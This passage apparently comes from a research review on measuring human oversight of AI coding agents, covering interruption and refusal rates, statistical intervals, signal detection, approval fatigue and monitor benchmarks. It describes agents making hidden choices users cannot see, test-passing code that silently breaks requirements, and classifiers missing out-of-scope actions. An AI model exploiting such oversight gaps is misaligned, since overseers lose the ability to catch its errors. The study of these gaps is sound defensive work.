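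Evaluators also need to time acceptances and refusals separately. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review, from several coding agents. Developers accepted fixes after a median of 1.2 hours, but rejections took a median of 24.3 hours and often more than a week. An evaluator who counted outcomes one day after submission would find at least three-quarters of the acceptances but only about half of the rejections, so the rejection rate would be too low. Some of the slow rejections weren't human decisions, because the coding agent Devin closes its own pull requests after a period of inactivity, often without any human reply.

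Permission prompts have the same problem on a shorter timescale. Four of the five harnesses in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* wait indefinitely for an answer, so an ignored prompt has no decision time. Dropping such prompts makes people look faster than they were. If a halt withdraws a prompt after five seconds, the evaluator knows only that the decision would have taken longer than five seconds. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients whose outcome is still unknown when a trial ends, can include these incomplete times. A simpler measure is the share of all prompts that people answered within a fixed time, such as 30 seconds.

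### Intervals for rare events

Refusals and halts are so rare that a rate alone is not very informative. The usual confidence interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on an approximation that fails for small counts. With one refusal in 60 prompts, it runs from −1.6% to 4.9%. With no refusals, it runs from 0% to 0%, although 60 prompts are not enough to show that people never refuse. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

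The Wilson interval is a better choice and needs no more data. It runs from 0.3% to 8.9% for one refusal in 60, from 0% to 6.0% for none in 60, and from 3.3% to 7.6% for the team's 20 refusals in 400 prompts.

In the prediction study, the fine-tuned Gemma caught 8 of 37 interventions, or 22%, and the same calculation gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 37%. GPT-4o also caught eight, and Claude caught 12. These differences could easily be chance. The total of 251 test steps makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because only the 37 interventions count in this comparison.

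### Many decisions by one person

All of these intervals assume independent decisions, but one person's decisions are not independent, because some people read every command and others approve everything. Steps within a run also depend on each other. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), a study of people correcting a robot, finds that the decision to intervene depends on what the robot did earlier as well as on its current state. Someone who has just caught an agent making a mistake will probably read the next command more carefully.

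Suppose the 400 prompts came from 20 developers, with 20 prompts each. One developer refused 15, another refused five, and the other 18 refused none. The overall refusal rate is still 5%, but the individual rates are 75%, 25% and 0%. Without the first developer, the team would have recorded five refusals in 380 prompts, or 1.3%.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for benchmark questions that come in groups, and it works equally well for decisions grouped by person. It adds to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of decisions within the same group, which is large when the members of a group tend to agree. For a refusal rate, this comes down to four steps:

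1. For each developer, subtract the number of refusals expected at the overall rate (here 5% of 20, or one) from the actual number. This gives 14, 4, and −1 for each of the other 18.
2. Square these differences and add them up: 196 + 16 + 18 = 230.
3. Divide by the square of the number of prompts: 230/400² = 0.00144.
4. Take the square root: 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

The ordinary formula gives 1.1 points, less than a third as much. The variance is about 12 times larger than it would be with independent decisions. This ratio is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. A design effect of 12 means that the 400 prompts contain about as much information as 33 independent ones. Recruiting more people would help much more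 than collecting another 400 prompts from the same 20 people, which would add very little.

Even 3.8 points is probably too small. Clustered standard errors tend to be too low when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50. CowCorpus has 20 participants, and so does each interface in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

One alternative is to resample. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for model evaluations, repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. If each of the 20 developers is a group, about 12% of the resamples would contain neither of the two who refused anything, giving a refusal rate of zero. The lower end of the 95% interval would therefore be 0%, which fairly reflects how little 20 people can establish when only two of them ever refuse.

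Another option is a model that estimates each person's tendency alongside the overall rate. Hossain and colleagues used one for their 960 decisions and warned that treating the decisions as independent would overstate precision. Their model also allows for differences between scenarios, since many participants saw the same ones. CowCorpus needs the same adjustment for its ten standard tasks. If one airline's website has a menu that the agent can't operate, up to 20 people may intervene for that reason alone.

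Grouping by person also affects how to test a predictor. The CowCorpus researchers put all the steps of a run in either the training set or the test set, but different runs by the same person could be split between the two. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts new runs by people whose habits it may already have learned. To measure how well it predicts runs by new people, the researchers would have to keep all runs by the people in the test set out of the training data.

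## How often people intervene in real use

Two large studies count how often people stop a coding agent while it is working. Anthropic analysed the use of its own product, and *SWE-chat* collected sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to about 9% of turns, depending on the study and the group of users. The two studies have conflicting results on whether the agent stops to ask a question more often than the user stops it. A third study covers agents in many industries, but it is a survey of designed limits and does not count interventions.

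### New and experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the field study behind the interruption rates given earlier, covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 to early 2026. Its comparison by experience includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also used full auto-approval, with no manual approval, more often. Its use rose from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

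Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, but it also offers other explanations. Experienced users may give agents harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings at the time asked for approval of each action, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect people changing a setting they disliked.

The experienced users are also unusual. Someone who signed up on 19 September and reached 750 sessions by 18 February, when the study came out, had averaged about five sessions a day. People who tried Claude Code and disliked it had stopped using it long before then. The curve therefore partly compares heavy users with everyone else. Following the same people from their first session would better test whether experience changes how they supervise.

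Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. (Claude judged both the difficulty and the success.) These averages are per session, whereas the 5% and 9% are shares of turns. In separate research on coding sessions, Anthropic found that a typical session has about four turns. If people interrupted 9% of turns, a session of that length would average 0.36 interruptions, and a session would need 60 turns to average 5.4. Either the employees' sessions were far longer than typical ones, or "intervention" covered much more than interruptions. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the rise among outside users.

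Many turns are also too short to interrupt. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled. A per-turn intervention rate counts a 20-second edit and a 45-minute project equally, although the user has far more time to step in during the project.

### Reasons for stopping

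To find out why turns end, Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, then group similar reasons. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | Claude lacked technical information or had something wrong | 32% |
| To obtain test output or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
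| To clear up an unclear or partial request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements partway through | 5% |

The reasons in the table account for 68% of interruptions, so almost a third had other causes. Only the largest group clearly concerns mistakes or missing knowledge. A faster server might prevent some of the interruptions in the 17% group. Another 14% came from people who had what they needed or preferred to do the next step, such as testing or committing the code, by hand. An evaluator who treated every interruption as a complaint would count these satisfied users against the agent.

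Claude inferred these reasons from the session, and the person who pressed the key may have had a different one. If someone interrupts a slow command because it's the wrong command, the interruption could easily be counted in the second row.

### Human involvement in API traffic

Anthropic also sells access to its models through an API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic sees the individual tool calls but can't reliably join them into sessions, so it can't calculate an interruption rate. It used Claude to classify, from the context of each call, whether a person was involved in some way. By this classification, a person was involved in 73% of calls overall, 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

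Anthropic warns readers to treat its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates forum posts reads text written by people, but nobody is supervising it. If one in ten of the calls that Claude counted as having human involvement were like this, the true share would be about 66% instead of 73%.

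There is also an error in the other direction, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see. The upper bound therefore applies only to involvement visible from the call itself. Involvement is also a much weaker notion than intervention, since a person who typed the request and approved everything afterwards would presumably count as involved.

### SWE-chat's interruptions and pushback

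The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts and about 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, and Baumann and colleagues use only these when they compare their results with Anthropic's.

The researchers divide sessions by who wrote the committed code. In 25.0% of sessions the human wrote all of it, in 33.9% the human and the agent both contributed, and in 41.1% the agent wrote more than 99%, which they call vibe coding. Across the three modes, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and Claude asked a clarifying question in 3.0% to 3.2%. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in every mode. Even people who leave nearly all the coding to the agent evidently still check what it did, or at least whether the code works.

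The pushback rate is much less certain than the interruption rate. Interruptions are marked in the log, but a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified the other prompts as pushback or not. On 100 prompts with agreed human labels, it correctly classified 79% by whether they were pushback of any kind. If that error rate held across the dataset and every error were in the same direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%, though in practice the errors will partly cancel. A larger model scored 83%, but the researchers chose the smaller one because each classification required the whole preceding conversation and the larger model cost too much.

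Their definition is also broad enough to include changes of requirements, so a developer who decides halfway through that the tests can wait counts as pushing back, even if the agent was doing exactly what they had asked. The 46% is best read as the share of prompts that redirect or object to the work, which is well above the share in which the agent had made a mistake.

Some of the variation comes from the kind of work. Pushback reached 74% in two groups of prompts, one about frontend interfaces and the other about debugging version-control metadata. The second group may reflect a single project more than coding agents in general, since 61% of its prompts came from Entire.io's own repository. The dataset grew from 205 repositories in the first release, in April, to 707 in the September version. It is now more varied but still covers only early adopters who work in public. Developers in companies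 with private code may supervise their agents differently.

### Why so many interruptions come at the plan

Claude Code calls `ExitPlanMode` to move from planning to execution. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns but made up only 0.1% of all calls (2,966 of 2 million). Shell commands that handle files were the last call in a similar share of interrupted turns, but they made up 12.3% of all calls, so that share is roughly what chance would produce.

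The two percentages for `ExitPlanMode` have different denominators. A turn can contain dozens of reads, edits and commands that run without asking the user, all of which count toward the 2 million calls. The plan usually comes once, before any code has changed, and the user has to decide whether to accept it. A user who dislikes the plan stops the agent there, which makes `ExitPlanMode` the last call of an interrupted turn.

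As a rough estimate from the published totals, users interrupted at about half of all plans. They interrupted 4.5% of turns, which is about 10,300 turns if each of the 229,000 prompts began one. Of those, 14.7%, or about 1,500, ended at a plan. The estimate falls to 35% if the interruption figures describe only Claude Code and its share of turns equals its share of sessions.

Hyrax's post about Claude Code's default settings reports a figure from Anthropic's production data that lies within this range. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. That is probably part of the reason, but rejecting a plan is also a normal way to revise it and loses no work. Most individual commands are routine and should be approved.

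Evaluators should report refusals of plans and of single actions separately. At these rates, adding ten plans to 100 permission prompts would raise the combined refusal rate from 3% to about 6%, even if the user judged both as before.

### The sessions that SWE-chat loses

*SWE-chat* has no logs from sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent had made. To test how much this matters, Baumann and colleagues in effect score every missing session as zero. The average success rating then falls from 73.2 to 65.9, 58.6 or 51.2 if developers abandoned 10%, 20% or 30% of all sessions, including the missing ones. Zero is a harsh score, because a developer might discard the code after learning what they needed from it.

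The missing sessions could also make the measured interruption rate too low. Suppose they contained 20% of all turns, and users interrupted one in five of those turns. The overall interruption rate would then be 7.6% instead of 4.5%. The one-in-five figure is invented, but a high rate is plausible. When the researchers read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings, one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything meaningful. Those sessions were in the dataset because some code was committed anyway, and many similar ones were probably left out.

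### Who stops the agent more often

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Interactive Claude Code use | Open-source coding sessions published with commits; rates below are for Claude Code |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| User interruptions | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5–5.2% of turns |
| Agent's clarifying questions | More frequent than interruptions | 3.0–3.2% of turns |
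| Pushback after a turn | – | About 46% of prompts |
| Full auto-approval | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | – |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |

In Anthropic's data, Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the gap widens as tasks get more complex. In *SWE-chat*, people interrupt more often than Claude asks. The datasets differ mainly in how often Claude asks questions, because *SWE-chat* users interrupt no more often than Anthropic's do. If Anthropic's users interrupted at least 5% of turns, Claude asked questions in more than 5%, compared with 3% in *SWE-chat*.

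The developers in *SWE-chat* may leave agents less to ask about. The most common type of user there is what Baumann and colleagues call an expert nitpicker, who has a stable goal and gives precise corrections. The question rate also depends on the task. Agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the prompt was about writing code, but in 2.7% when it was about understanding or testing code. A population that mostly wrote new code could therefore have a question rate above 5%, though its users would also interrupt more. Researchers would need Anthropic's task mix to reweight *SWE-chat* to match it. The lost sessions are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because restoring them would probably add more interruptions than questions and so widen it.

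**Product version.** Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced that mode on 24 March, after the field study had ended. Auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking, so it could have reduced the number of questions. If it did, the question rate in *SWE-chat* should have started high and fallen during the spring. Baumann and colleagues find that the rate was relatively stable from January to September, which is fairly good evidence against this explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Entire.io's tool launched publicly only on 10 February and few sessions can overlap with Anthropic's study period.

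*SWE-chat* counts a clarifying question only when Claude uses its dedicated question tool. If Claude ends its reply by asking in ordinary text which of two designs the user prefers, the turn looks like any other completed turn. Anthropic used a model to read completed turns and produce its table of reasons, which includes requests for test results and credentials that Claude could easily make in ordinary text. If Anthropic counted clarifying questions as broadly, it would get a higher rate than *SWE-chat* from identical behaviour. This difference in definition is the most likely explanation. Someone could test it on the public transcripts by classifying Claude's closing message in each turn and adding the questions found there. Finding them in another three turns per hundred would be enough to reverse the order in *SWE-chat*.

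Counting by turn or by session can also change whether interruptions or questions appear more common. For example, if 100 sessions of four turns each contain 16 interruptions concentrated in eight sessions and 12 questions spread over 12 sessions, interruptions are more common per turn (4% to 3%), but questions are more common per session (12% to 8%). Anthropic compares questions with interruptions across 500,000 sessions grouped by the complexity of the goal, so it matters whether it counted turns or sessions. Anyone with the *SWE-chat* data can calculate both rates and see whether the order changes.

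To find out how much of the gap comes from the population, researchers would need to apply one definition to both sets of logs. That may become possible. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Oxford and Stanford. The Stanford group is the Social and Language Technologies Lab, whose members Baumann and colleagues thank for feedback on *SWE-chat*. Counting uses of the question tool in Anthropic's own sessions would be a small and very informative project.

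Neither study supports a reliable hourly rate of intervention. *SWE-chat* reports a median turn of about 20 seconds and a 90th percentile under a minute and a half, but it also reports mean turn lengths of 6.3 minutes for code-writing prompts and 3.5 minutes for reviewing ones. These figures are hard to reconcile unless a small share of turns are extremely long. Its interruption rates also can't be compared directly with the rates from CowCorpus, which counts an interval of steps taken by the human as an intervention and so leaves out users who press stop and only type a message.

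### Limits on agents in other industries

Coding is unusual in having logs that researchers can study, so for other work the best evidence is what developers report. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in a pilot, in fields including finance, technology and corporate services.

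Their best-known result is that 68% of these agents execute at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% execute fewer than five. Respondents reported how many steps an agent can run before it requires user input, so these figures describe a design limit rather than how often people choose to intervene. An agent that pauses after its tenth step is counted the same whether its users always tell it to continue or always reject its work.

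Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the Wilson interval around 68% runs from 56% to 79%. The sample also over-represents people in the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence about practice and caution against reading them as fixed estimates of prevalence.

Ten steps may not be very restrictive. In Anthropic's data from October to April, each prompt to Claude Code led to about ten actions on average, so many of these business agents may stop about as often as a coding agent finishes a turn. The comparison is loose, because a "step" in the survey may not be a single tool call.

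The interviews are more useful for understanding which interventions could appear in a log. In one case, an agent recommends how to deal with a software incident and engineers carry out the recommendation themselves. An engineer who thinks the advice is wrong doesn't follow it, and that refusal goes unrecorded unless the interface prompts the engineer to enter it. Pan and colleagues also found that 15 of the 20 systems could work asynchronously, with some processing requests hourly or overnight. No one halts an overnight batch partway through because a step looks wrong. In such systems people intervene mostly by rejecting finished work, and an evaluator who looked only for halts would find almost none.

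### What has changed since February

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93%. The share not approved has fallen from 7% to 3%. Removing harmless prompts would normally raise that share, so it probably didn't cause the fall. Possible causes include better proposals from newer models, less attentive users, or a change in what Anthropic counts.

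The change of default matters more for future measurements. When Anthropic ran its field study, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and shell command unless the user changed the settings. Since August 2026, new users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode. They start out approving about as few actions by hand as experienced users did in February, but without those users' hundreds of sessions of practice. Their interruption rate could be higher than 5% because they have fewer prompts at which to object, or lower because they haven't learned when to step in.

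Other companies' telemetry could help answer this if they define a turn the same way. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses proprietary data from Claude Code, finds that the top 0.1% of agents run for more than an hour, compared with 55 minutes for the corresponding turns in *SWE-chat*. It defines a turn as a sequence of interactions bounded by human input. If selecting "yes" at a permission prompt counts as input, a developer in Manual mode ends one turn and starts another with every approval. Switching that developer to auto mode would then make the agent's turns much longer and the interruption rate per turn higher, even if the developer pressed stop as often as before.

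## What an intervention, or its absence, says about the agent

A refusal rate can change even when the agent's proposals stay the same. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, all four groups of reviewers judged the same mix of safe and unsafe proposals. Reviewers who saw only a short description of each action refused 27% of them, while those who saw the action's consequences refused 45%. Someone who knew only these two rates might conclude that the second group had a worse agent. A refusal depends on what the agent proposes, what the interface shows and how the person judges it, so the rate alone doesn't measure any one of these.

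### Hits, misses and false alarms

An evaluator can't separate the agent's behavior from the overseer's without knowing which actions were harmful. Ordinary logs don't record this, but the evaluator can plant some harmful actions and see whether the overseer stops them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for evidence of a problem among many harmless events. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

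Suppose an evaluator plants 50 harmful actions among 950 harmless ones. A careful overseer reads the actions and refuses 49. Another overseer refuses 49 at random without reading any.

| Outcome | Action | Decision | Careful overseer | Random overseer (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Harmful | Refused | 30 | 2 |
| Miss | Harmful | Accepted | 20 | 48 |
| False alarm | Harmless | Refused | 19 | 47 |
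| Correct acceptance | Harmless | Accepted | 931 | 903 |

The careful overseer and the random overseer both have a refusal rate of 4.9%. The careful overseer's hit rate, or recall, is 60% (30/50), and their false-alarm rate is 2% (19/950). The random overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both about 5%. Without labels on the actions, the two logs would look equally good.

If the evaluator knows an overseer's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, they can also work backwards from refusals to the agent. When a share π of the agent's actions is harmful, the refusal rate is r = πH + (1 − π)F, which gives:

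π = (r − F) / (H − F)

If the careful overseer refuses 4.9% of another, unlabelled set of actions, the estimated share of harmful actions is (0.049 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02), or 5%. For the random overseer, H and F are equal and the formula divides by zero, because random refusals contain no information about the agent. The careful overseer's estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 3% instead of 2%, the estimate would fall to 3.3%.

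*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses two further measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a person distinguishes harmful from harmless actions. The criterion, c, is how much evidence they need before they object. The formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means the person is more reluctant to refuse.

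Applied to the decisions that Hossain and colleagues published, the formulas give:

| Interface | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

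Reviewers with more information were better at recognising unsafe actions, but they were also readier to refuse anything. The second change matters a lot. If the first group had kept its sensitivity and adopted the last group's criterion, it would have refused 67% of the unsafe actions, along with 21% of the safe ones. A study that reported only the fall in unsafe approvals would credit the interface with more insight than it gave people. (These values pool the decisions of 20 people per group, so they are approximate.)

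### Overseers who miss errors and feel sure

After their user tests of Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran two studies in which people checked finished runs. In the first, 12 people used three kinds of summary. They correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with text linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

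The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface and tested it on 12 other people. Each person judged four runs with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the runs in each set had a wrong answer. Accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%. The published averages imply that people caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces, 13 of 24, and that the whole gain came from false alarms, which fell from two to none. People found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, with average confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

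Neither the agent nor the group had changed in any way that mattered for catching errors, but a log of these decisions would show 15 rejections with the old interface and 13 with the new. A reader could mistake that drop for a sign of a better agent or a more trusting group.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied the same problem with a coding agent. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee correct code.

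Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they failed as when they succeeded.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, these participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running the code or asking the agent to review it. But much of this activity couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

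Of the 43 failures, 34 occurred because the participant never produced evidence that would expose the defect. In five, the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but couldn't fix it. An interface that displayed more test results might help with the first group, but participants in the second group needed help interpreting the evidence.

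Counting activity could reverse the ranking of overseers. In tasks where participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% in tasks where they didn't. The tasks where they fixed it also took them almost twice as long, 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8. The pauses are consistent with reading and thinking, which a keystroke log would record as inactivity.

### What planted faults cannot imitate

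By planting faults, an evaluator can count the ones people miss, which is impossible from a log of refusals alone. But the resulting recall applies only to faults like those planted. In the Python study, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task, so an evaluator could make the same people look much better or worse by choosing different defects.

People also become more alert once they know faults are likely. After the first three tasks, participants saw their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the rise, but the suspicion is specific to a test. In real use, a developer might see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one.

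This alertness may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the result is still a good reason to plant faults far apart. An evaluator who plants 50 faults in an afternoon will probably measure better supervision than the agent usually gets.

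Low stakes can bias the result in the other direction. Another participant said they put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Someone protecting their own production database might read much more carefully.

Personal knowledge, such as the developer's reason for keeping `old_results`, is even harder to reproduce. An evaluator can tell a participant that a directory matters, but the test then becomes whether the participant remembers an instruction. A planted command also lacks the explanation a real agent might give, which could reveal the mistake or make the command sound sensible.

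### Approval fatigue

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts could come from careful review of mostly harmless commands or from clicking without reading. To test which explanation was right, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage.

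Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that it had allowed.

These are the most direct numbers available on approval fatigue, and they are bad for human review. Real users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, those who had already seen 50 prompts could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default. Unless the position of the dangerous prompt was random, part of the decline could have occurred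 because people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

Approval also rises over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who reviewed pull requests from coding agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, and approval of pull requests written by humans fell over the same period, so reviewers probably didn't become more lenient in general. It is harder to rule out that the agents improved. In separate models for 343 reviewers, approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the calendar date for only 46%, which favours habituation. But experience and date increase together, so the models can't fully separate their effects, and a pull request of the same size may contain better code.

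A long series of approvals is poor evidence of trust in an agent, because people may be approving its actions without checking them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners who were interviewed or surveyed described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

Showing people fewer prompts could reduce reviewer fatigue, but the evidence that it makes oversight safer is mixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds with a simulated reviewer that sending fewer actions to a tiring person can be safer. In an experiment with real people, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who wrote standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but 60% of out-of-scope actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people decided on every action.

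Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead did so because a participant approved them at the prompt, so the rules were not to blame for most of these actions. The experiment shows that people can readily approve unwanted actions even when the interface seldom interrupts them. It doesn't disprove approval fatigue, because the two conditions differed in several ways and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

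### A reliable agent, a trusting person or a hidden choice

Few interventions may mean that the agent seldom does anything wrong, that the overseer trusts it too much, or that the overseer never saw the choice they would have objected to. To help distinguish these explanations, evaluators can measure the share of obvious planted faults the overseer catches and arrange an independent audit of the actions the overseer accepted.

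| Explanation | Recall on visible planted faults | Audit of accepted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, attentive person | High | Few faults |
| Reliable agent, inattentive person | Low | Few faults |
| Faulty agent, trusting person | Low | Many faults, including visible ones |
| Hidden choices | High | Many faults that the interface didn't show |

The second row is easy to overlook. An agent can be so reliable that nobody supervises it properly, and its record will show no interventions until it makes a serious mistake.

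A permission prompt can be entirely true and still not show the user a choice the agent has made. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file breaks the instruction.

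*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without prompts and so had given up on supervising each one. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, users were still answering prompts but lacked the information to answer them well, because the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the script contains.

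AgentMonBench, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues introduce in their paper on oversight evidence, tests whether a monitoring model can find choices like these and bring them to the user. It has three parts:

- **SpecGAP** removes important conditions from a task's written requirements. The monitor has to notice what the code does where the document no longer specifies anything. In one example, the missing rule is how to score unanswered questions, and changing it can reverse a ranking of models.
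- **SilentSwap** leaves the document intact and changes the code in five places. Each change passes the existing tests but breaks a documented requirement, for example by accepting answers with a similar meaning where the document demands an exact match.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions from *SWE-chat*. The monitor sees the session up to the moment before a user objected, and has to identify the decision that needed checking.

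SilentSwap is especially relevant to low intervention rates. A user who relies on passing tests would have no reason to object to any of its 500 changes, so the session log would look the same as if the agent had followed the document.

Current models find these choices only some of the time. On FeedbackTrace, the eight monitors scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for identifying the decision, where 1 is perfect. Sun and colleagues' method of organising the evidence into a graph raised the scores of seven of the eight, but the best score was still only 0.52. A monitor at this level could usefully flag some hidden choices, but there could still be others when it flags none.

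FeedbackTrace also can't include choices that no user noticed, because its targets come from users' objections. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested auto mode's classifier, which let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the test omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. The true miss rate could be higher if those were also the hardest to recognise. SpecGAP and SilentSwap avoid this selection because the researchers created the faults, though such faults may differ from the ones agents introduce on their own.

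### Whether experienced users supervise actively

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than less experienced users, and they also approve more actions automatically. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. If that monitoring is effective, experienced users should also catch more faults.

In the Python study, participants who often delegated work to AI agents were no more thorough and fixed no more silent defects than those who seldom did. Skill in Python was more useful, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only 36 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience with agents. Participants also reviewed finished code, and someone who overlooks a defect there, such as a missing refund, may still be good at stopping an agent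 that has gone off course.

Other evidence also gives reason for doubt. The pull-request reviewers became more approving with experience. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan reliably showed what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. The second assumption led participants in the Python study to miss silent defects.

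Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish behavioural oversight, meaning visible acts such as testing and inspecting, from effective oversight, meaning finding and fixing the problem. Anthropic's data are good evidence that experienced users do more behavioural oversight. They don't establish that these users do more effective oversight, partly because many interruptions have nothing to do with an error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 turns contain a serious fault. A new user interrupts 50 turns and an experienced user interrupts 90, but each interrupts ten of the faulty ones. The interruption rate is higher for the experienced user, at 9% rather than 5%, but recall, the share of faulty turns interrupted, is 50% for both.

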